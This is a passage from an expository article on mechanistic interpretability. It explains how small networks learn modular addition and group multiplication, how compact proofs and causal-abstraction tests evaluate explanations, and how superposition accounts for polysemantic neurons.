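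They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right but failed on the rest, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. The network must have found a general method, and Nanda and colleagues set out to work out that method from the weights.

They found that the network turns addition into rotation. It represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the angles for a and b, using identities from school trigonometry:

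cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is the position of a + b on a circle. The network needs no extra step to find the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the start. Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by adding up a few frequencies:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The actual network also gives each frequency its own weight. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so every term is largest when c is the right answer.

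A smaller case shows why the network uses several frequencies. Let p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

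With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.62, so a little noise could reverse the order. The answers with the second-highest score differ for each frequency, so when the scores from all three are added, the correct answer totals 3 and every other answer totals −0.5.

The network for 113 relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula to all 1.4 million of its scores, with one adjustable weight per frequency, and it explained 95% of the variance. (A perfect reconstruction would explain 100%, and always guessing the average would explain 0%.) Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

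A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also used ablations, which remove part of what a network computes to see how its output changes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, a tiny improvement in absolute terms because the loss was only 0.00000024 to begin with. A more convincing test removed the ten combinations of activations through which the neurons affect the scores, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

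The account also helped to explain grokking. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would perform with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The rotation method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data. Accuracy on new pairs jumped much later, when a training penalty on large weights had removed the memorised answers from the network.

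This explanation is among the most complete of any trained network. But it took a lot of manual work, and the task needed only one circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one computation.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use another method. They called the first method the clock. It has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, and attention can do this because it multiplies embeddings by weights that depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with constant attention weights. These networks can only add the two embeddings before passing them to the neurons.

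The average of two points on a circle is the point midway between them, inside the circle. Seen from the centre, it lies in the direction of half the total angle, or exactly opposite. The network therefore has to double an angle, and it can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons produce absolute values easily. The two-neuron network described earlier computes one, the distance |x − y|. Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc and the network only has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. Its scores are

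score(c) = Σ |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is small when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. For example, when p = 7, a = 5 and b = 1, the right answer is 6. At frequency 1, the clock's score is 1 for 6 and 0.62 for the nearest wrong answers. The pizza's scores are much closer together, at 0.22 and 0.14. But at frequency 2, 5 and 1 are neighbours on the circle, and when frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are combined, the pizza's score is 1.75 for 6 and 0.22 for the best wrong answer.

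Zhong and colleagues tested the formula on a network with fixed attention, keeping one of its circles at a time. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the scores. The clock formula explained about 75%, which someone who had tried only that formula might have taken as rough confirmation. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right and failed at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right.

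"The Clock and the Pizza" then varied how much of its learned attention a network kept. As that share increased, networks changed from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks changed at a higher share. Some networks probably used a mix of the two.

Neither method accounts for most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. By their strict test, the embeddings formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer networks and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition. These counts don't support that description, though it may be true under a looser definition, or of the networks that researchers have chosen to analyse.

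### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) think the two methods are versions of one. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they compare what the networks do to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both sets.

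A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but approximate sets are enough. In the table for p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4, so only 2 has a positive score at all three frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies will probably separate the right answer clearly from the others, and that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p. The number of frequencies grew in about this way in the clocks, pizzas and simpler networks they trained. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks used frequencies that correspond to exact cosets more often than others. This is good evidence for the comparison with cosets, because neither the clock nor the pizza formula gives a reason for those frequencies to be more common.

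They unify the clock and the pizza by leaving out the details in which the two differ, much as programmers can write the same search algorithm with different data structures. Working out which sums are hardest for a pizza network still requires the pizza formula. Some questions also remain open at every level of detail. McCracken and colleagues don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why the simplest networks learn all the possible frequencies while those with more layers or trainable embeddings learn only a few.

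Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, later made the stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock and pizza networks hardly differ. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, they found the same disc of midpoints as in a pizza network, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. After studying 703 networks of each design, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

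Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues have strong evidence about the first layer of neurons, but it doesn't remove every difference between the clock and pizza networks. Zhong and colleagues had tested whether a small change to the embedding of a affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the embedding of b. The average similarity was 0.99 for their pizza network and 0.33 for their clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated this test on their own networks and found cases where it didn't separate the two designs, but their statistics still showed a strong difference overall. They also report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention respond to a product of the inputs. The clock account probably overstated how much multiplication attention performs, but these networks don't quite fit the pizza account either. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as the same algorithm,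 which other researchers have tried to define formally.

### Networks that combine rearrangements

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and each can be undone by one in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S5, where the order of operations matters. Researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements, a and b, and predict the single rearrangement ab that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

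*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate c. The score for c is the trace of the final matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab, because then the operations cancel. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the rotation method is a special case.

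The main network for S5 used two representations. The simpler one assigns 1 to rearrangements made up of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The other assigns each rearrangement a 4×4 matrix whose trace is the number of objects left in place, minus one. A candidate c therefore scores 4 if it sends all five objects to the same places as ab, and at most 2 otherwise, since two different rearrangements must send at least two objects to different places.

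Together the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and the loss fell by 70% when Chughtai and colleagues kept only that part of the scores. But networks trained from different starting weights used different representations, so analyzing one network didn't show which ones another would use.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described networks of the same kind in terms of cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S5 that send the first object to third place form a coset. On their account, the network uses the cosets that contain a and b to determine which ones contain ab. They supported this account with interventions, changing activations inside the network and observing the effect on its output.

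These accounts use different terms but overlap considerably. The trace of the larger matrices depends on how many objects ab and c send to the same place, which is the number of cosets of this kind that contain both ab and c. But the accounts describe different steps inside the network, so at least one had to be incomplete.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both earlier accounts were incomplete. They found a small set of points in the weights that neither account had mentioned. For the larger representation of S5 there are five points, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrices move them exactly as a rearrangement moves the five objects. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and the neurons' contributions add up to a score that depends only on how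 c differs from the right answer. The matrices that move the points belong to the representation, and the rearrangements that send one given point to another form a coset, so it is easy to see why one earlier team found representations and the other found cosets.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues added a third account. To compare it with the earlier two, they adopted a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

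Suppose we want to prove that a network is at least 95% accurate over all possible inputs. Running it on every input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but takes far too long for any large model. At the other extreme, we can prove that the accuracy is at least 0% without any computation. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to check many inputs at once, and so prove a bound above 0% with less computation than running every input.

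Gross and colleagues write a program that takes the network's weights, uses the explanation to reduce computation, and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower the bound but never raise it above the true accuracy. The record of the program's run is part of the proof, so a faster program gives a shorter proof. A better explanation should produce a shorter proof, a bound closer to the true accuracy, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) applies ideas from the philosophy of science about what makes a good explanation, and treats the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

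Their networks had to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention layer and no layer of neurons after it. The explanation was that attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, regardless of order, and that the network then copies whatever has the most weight. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. The averages for three of them were:

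| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses only part of the explanation. Gross and colleagues show that if a network of this design gets all the relevant simplified sequences right, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also get the original sequence right. Checking only the simplified sequences reduces the computation by a factor of about four million compared with brute force, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

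Sub-cubic proofs use the whole explanation. Some of them treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number, which is nearly true, and then allow for the error. These proofs gave better bounds for networks whose attention was closer to this pattern, as we would expect if the method measures faithfulness. But the bound also depends on how skilfully someone writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding up errors, the sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 35% instead of 70% for the same networks and explanation.

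Wu and colleagues applied the method to S5. Their explanation yielded a proof that ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get any useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone with less computation than brute force. This favours the revised account, though its supporters also wrote the proofs for the rival accounts. For the other 55% of networks, a low bound could mean either that the network works differently or that the proof underestimates its accuracy.

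Compact proofs also exist for modular addition. Wu and colleagues cite work by Chun Hei Yip and others, who found that the neurons in such a network can be understood as approximating an integral by a sum, and used this to bound the network's error with little computation. Their finding explains how neurons that only add and cut off negative values can produce something close to a product, which the rotation account had left vague.

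### Why the proofs have been hard to scale

In an ordinary ablation, researchers replace the unexplained part of a network with zero or an average value, but a proof has to allow for whichever values would do the most damage. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Nobody had a short explanation of why the errors didn't build up that way in the real network, and Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there isn't one.

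This gets worse in deeper networks. If a proof can show only that each layer at most doubles an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten more layers.

Proofs also take a lot of labour, because someone has had to write a new one by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general procedure that avoids this by turning a crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a second network trained to rewrite the activations of many of the model's layers as sums of a few features, which are properties of the input that the model is thought to represent. So far the procedure works only in principle, because the errors are too large to guarantee anything about a whole model, even a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories.

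The procedure does give meaningful bounds for single layers of neurons. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof keeps only the strongest one. That feature accounted for about 30% of the total on average. Penalizing the others when training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's share to 80% but increased the error in reconstructing the activations by about 20%.

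Other methods prove claims about circuits rather than about overall accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an automated search for circuits with guarantees that hold over continuous ranges of inputs. The search relies on existing software for verifying neural networks, which is improving quickly but still can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might give up worst-case proofs and instead estimate accuracy by assuming that errors behave typically. Such estimates would probably be easier to obtain for large models, but they would not rule out rare failures, which are a large part of why researchers want a proof.

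## Matching a network to a readable algorithm

Researchers who explain a small arithmetic network usually name an algorithm and then look for signs of it in the weights and activations. Causal abstraction is interpretability's main formal theory of when such an explanation is correct. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step inside the network affects the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability in general.

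### Swapping one step between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. A person might add a and b first and then add c to the result. This is the high-level algorithm, and we can write it as a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one:

S = a + b

output = S + c

To claim that the network works this way, we also need an alignment map that specifies which network activations correspond to S. We can then test the claim with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that correspond to S. Then we run it on a second input, the base, but partway through we replace those activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish.

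If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the output without a swap is 6. In the algorithm, the swap changes S from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the output becomes 12. The network passes this test if it also outputs 12.

But an output of 12 doesn't confirm that the network adds a and b first. Each number in this source is 3 more than the corresponding number in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two of them raises the output by 6. The source (2, 5, 9) is more informative.

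| What the swapped activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |

With the second source, an output of 10 supports the claim, and the other outputs in the table are evidence against it. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares competing accounts of this kind, layer by layer, in a small language model trained to add three numbers.

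Geiger and colleagues consider the account exactly right only if the outputs match for every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million swaps. In practice, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

An older method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a quantity such as a + b from the network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that quantity, so Geiger and colleagues prefer interventions, which measure how the activations affect the output. They tried interventions on two networks that judge how one sentence relates to another, using sentences with many words like "every", "no" and "not". One network got 88% of the hardest test cases right and partly matched an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase.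 The other got 46% right and showed no such structure.

But a single accuracy score can mislead. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (2, 1, 9). Since a + b is 3 in both, the correct output after the swap is still 6, and swapping activations that have no effect on the output would also give 6. If most test pairs are like this, a worthless alignment map will score well. *PLOT* (2026) therefore separates swaps that should change the variable from those that should not. An accuracy of 80% could also mean that the algorithm fits some kinds of input perfectly and others badly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which the proposed algorithm is almost exactly right. In a toy logic task, these groups also helped improve the algorithm.

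### Maps that mix neurons together

In the simplest version of causal abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own set of neurons. But trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to handle such cases. The method rotates a layer's activations, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. It then swaps one or more of the new coordinates between inputs, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. A training procedure adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's outputs as often as possible.

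The extra freedom can be necessary. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained on a task that psychologists also give to children and animals. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation, either "same" or "different". The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match this algorithm to any sets of neurons in the network, but they could match it after applying a rotation.

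A rotation is a linear map, meaning that it only multiplies activations by fixed numbers and adds the results. The theory also allows nonlinear maps, as long as we can reverse them to turn the altered coordinates back into activations.

### Why any algorithm can match any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The proof rests on fairly weak assumptions. It must be possible to list the inputs, even if the list is endless, as it is for texts. In every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must be reachable from some activations. The network also needs enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

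The assumption that different inputs produce different activations holds for the usual kind of language model, even though many operations inside a network discard information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for models both before and during training. They also ran billions of checks on six models and found no two inputs with the same activations.

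To see how the proof works, suppose the adding network really adds b and c first. Since each input has its own activations, we can make a table that matches each input's activations to its value of a + b. For the source (2, 5, 9), this value is 7. Swapping it into the base (1, 2, 3) changes the algorithm's output to 7 + 3 = 10. We then give the network activations to continue from, choosing ones that make it output 10. These exist by assumption, and we add them to the table too. If we do this for every combination, the network will pass every test, even though it never adds a and b first.

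We did all of the algorithm's calculations ourselves when we wrote the table, a + b in the first part and the correct outputs in the second. The network contributed only a distinct set of activations for each input and an output for whatever activations we gave it. We could have made an equally successful table for an algorithm that adds a and c first, or for one that nobody would ever use. A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

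### A perfect match with an untrained model

A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that they can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find them by training reversible neural networks as alignment maps. Their main language task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name.

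The researchers tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. Even after full training, the two smallest could not do the task. Yet the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose parameters were still random numbers.

A model with random parameters cannot determine who received the mango, so the correct names must have come from the alignment map, which was trained to find activations that made the model output them. In earlier studies, simpler maps had sometimes produced above-chance scores on random models too, but here the random model's score was perfect, so the trained model could not score higher.

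The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps of training. A map with eight layers gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training, so its high accuracy wasn't evidence that the model had learned the task. A linear map reached almost perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

Training doesn't find every map that the theorem guarantees. On the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. It scored about 50% with every kind of map, possibly because the networks used as maps were too small. Such a failure can't reliably rule out a false explanation, since a larger map might succeed.

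### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network represents in some other way, but if we allow every map, we can find any variable we like. We have no theory for deciding which maps to allow between these extremes.

Most researchers have chosen linear maps, usually on the grounds that later parts of the network can easily use a variable whose value is a weighted sum of activations. Linear maps have also worked well in studies of how language models handle arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall. In the experiment with names, the linear map followed the model's ability more closely than the complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues took this as a reason to favour linear maps, but acknowledged that they couldn't formalize this intuition.

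Some networks use non-linear representations, and the restriction would be hard to defend if this were common. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the direction of the activations encoded the symbol and their size encoded its position in the sequence. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no similar case in a large language model, though there is evidence that these models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs at least two coordinates.

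Linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose that in some layer of the adding network, one neuron already holds the total, a + b + c, and another holds a leftover copy of c that no later layer uses. Subtracting the second from the first gives a + b. For the base (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 6 and 3, a difference of 3. For the source (2, 5, 9), they hold 16 and 9, a difference of 7. We swap in the source's difference of 7 and keep the base's copy of c at 3. The first neuron then has to be 7 + 3 = 10, and the network outputs 10.

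The network has already finished the addition, but this test will succeed for every pair of inputs and so seem to show that the layer holds a + b and that the network has yet to add c. If the leftover number were a instead of c, the same kind of subtraction would seem to show just as convincingly that the network adds b and c first.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found false matches of this general kind in real language models. Their maps use two directions in a model's activations. One separates inputs by some property, and pushing the activations along the other changes the output. A linear map can join the two directions so that the property appears to control the output, even if the model never connects them. The researchers prove that this is possible whenever the first direction separates the inputs well enough, and prove a similar result for rotations under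 stricter conditions.

In one experiment, researchers trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "The man next to the counter" would lead to "is" and "The woman next to the counter" to "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, yet swapping "gender" strongly affected which verbs the model preferred.

That example is harmless because nobody would believe the explanation. The second is more worrying because its explanation had already appeared in a benchmark for interpretability methods as a plausible account of how models add two-digit numbers. In that account, a variable in the model records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so replacing the variable's value in the first sum with its value from the second should change 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find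 this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, but swaps made with a slightly more flexible linear map produced the expected changes.

The researchers then removed the two directions used in the map. The model's accuracy on sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. If the model relied on these two directions to carry digits, its accuracy should have fallen much further. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model normally adds without using the "variable" the researchers had found with the map.

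### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but respond to it differently. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. Many philosophers responded by tightening the definition, but Geiger, Harding and Icard would rather keep a permissive one. Even a contrived map gives real control over a network, because it shows what to change to get each output the algorithm predicts. They therefore accept that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every such algorithm explains how the network behaves.

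In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that nobody used to find the explanation. Suppose we fit an alignment map for the task with two pairs of objects, using only shapes and faces. If the network has a general variable for "the second pair is the same", the map should still locate it when we show the network a pair of arrows, whereas a table made for shapes and faces would have no entries for arrows.

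Some evidence supports this proposal. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite a study by Jing Huang and others that found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer unfamiliar versions of a question correctly.

Testing the map on new inputs seems the most promising reply, but it depends on how new the inputs are. The maps for untrained models worked on sentences outside the maps' training data, as long as the names were familiar. The map for carrying also worked on new sums. An ordinary test set, with more examples of the same kind, would not have revealed a problem with either kind of map.

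Researchers can also predict a model's behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that certain attention patterns predicted which models would apply a rule based on sentence structure to new inputs. Interventions suggested that the same patterns suppressed this behaviour. The patterns are still useful for predicting which models will generalise, but they would be a poor guide to how the models do it.

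### Several explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied whether the field's tests single out one explanation. Borrowing a term from statistics, they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards. They trained networks small enough for a computer to search through the possible explanations.

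Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate it from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the first is 0 and the second is 1.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to align them with the network that gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. They then started from circuits instead and found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each part as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways.

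These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection. But two different algorithms did fit the same network perfectly, even without an elaborate alignment map, so the test could not distinguish between them.

The problem got worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, so the problem may be less severe in models that have to do many things with the same neurons. Nobody can run such a search on a large language model. The largest network that Méloux and colleagues examined distinguishes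 handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Whether it matters that a network has two incompatible explanations depends on what the explanation is for. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants only to predict and control a network may be content with either of two explanations that work, but incompatible explanations are a problem for someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers. Preferring the simpler explanation may not solve this problem. Méloux and colleagues see little reason to reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron.

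### Counting the cost of an explanation

Simplicity is more useful for detecting contrived alignments, provided that we count the map as part of the explanation. "Add a and b, then add c" is a short description, but if we match it to a network using a table with an entry for each combination of the 1,000 possible inputs and the 19 possible values of a + b, the table has 19,000 entries. The linear map that used the leftover copy of c needs only four numbers, so we could not have detected that contrived alignment by counting the size of the map.

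Researchers had a similar debate about probes, because a complicated probe can memorise the right answers instead of finding them in the network. Some proposed measuring a probe's complexity along with its accuracy, but they never agreed on how to balance the two.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat the balance as a matter of description length. They start from a principle in statistics that favours whichever model takes the fewest bits to describe, once we add the bits needed to correct its errors. To apply it to explanations, they first set a limit on the error. An explanation has to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part of the network does to within that limit. Among explanations that meet this condition, they prefer the one with the lowest total cost:

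total cost = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and how they fit together. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation, so reducing the total lowers that bound.

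Lowering the representation cost can raise the interpretation cost. Suppose a new way of dividing a network into parts reduces the representation cost from 1,000 bits to 700. If the new parts are so unfamiliar that the interpretation cost rises from 200 bits to 600, the total rises from 1,200 to 1,300 and the explanation is worse. A more compact description is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation, which Gauderis and colleagues call the parsimony criterion. An elaborate alignment map adds many bits to the interpretation cost because we need it to connect the network's parts with our own concepts.

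Causal abstraction can only test an algorithm that someone has already thought of. Gauderis and colleagues want to search for simple parts first and use them to come up with algorithms to test. A computer could do much of this search, since the representation cost doesn't depend on who reads the explanation. But it does depend on the code used to count the bits, which somebody has to choose. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people expect to understand, such as parts with few connections.

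The interpretation cost differs between readers. An engineer can follow the sines and cosines in the account of modular addition with almost no effort, but someone who has never studied trigonometry would have to learn it first. Gauderis and colleagues include this cost in the formula but don't provide a way to measure it for a real person. The user also has to decide how much error to allow and on which inputs accuracy matters.

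They hope that compressing a model will usually make it easier to understand. They prove that it will if the code ranks models by how hard they are to interpret, but we can't check the ranking without knowing how hard each model is to interpret. Otherwise, their hope depends on the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of systems like these. The proofs don't assume this conjecture. If it is false for some network, we might find a short, accurate description of that network and still be unable to relate its parts to anything we know.

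## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

For several years, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, was the standard example of a part of a network that matched no human idea. It fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neuron to represent unrelated things, so they stopped studying neurons directly and trained second networks to separate those things. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the original evidence, argued that researchers had misread it.

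### A neuron with two subjects

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed studying neural networks the way biologists study cells, by closely examining individual neurons and even individual weights. They were surprised by how much of InceptionV1 they could understand. Some neurons detected curves, and later neurons combined the curves into circles. Others assembled a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, or a car from wheels and windows. The weights gave evidence for a name like "car", because they connected the neuron to detectors for the parts of a car.

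Researchers call the neuron that responded to cats and cars polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to describe, because a neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of those things is in the picture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) used the cat-and-car neuron as an example when it concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

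*Zoom In* offered an explanation for polysemanticity based on another part of InceptionV1, where a neuron for cars was connected to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network saved space by storing the car feature across neurons that already detected other things. This idea became known as superposition.

### Six subjects in four neurons

A small made-up network shows how superposition could work. It has four neurons but must represent six subjects, so a different pair of neurons represents each subject.

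| Subject | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 and 2 |
| Car | 1 and 3 |
| Boat | 1 and 4 |
| Tree | 2 and 3 |
| Flower | 2 and 4 |
| Chair | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 fires for cats, cars and boats, and anyone who studied it alone would be puzzled. But a neuron in the next layer can still detect cats. If n₁ and n₂ are the activations of the first two neurons, and each is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't, the next neuron can compute

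max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

This is 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the other five subjects.

The scheme breaks down when subjects appear together. A picture of a car and a flower turns on all four neurons, so the formula gives a false positive for a cat. Superposition therefore works only if most subjects are absent most of the time, which is a reasonable assumption about the world. Its advantage grows quickly with size, since 100 neurons have 4,950 pairs. Real networks could give each feature its own direction in the space of activations instead of using exact pairs. A space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles and so barely interfere.

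If networks do this, we can learn little from which subjects share a neuron. We could have paired cats with chairs in the table, and the network would have worked just as well.

### Undoing the packing

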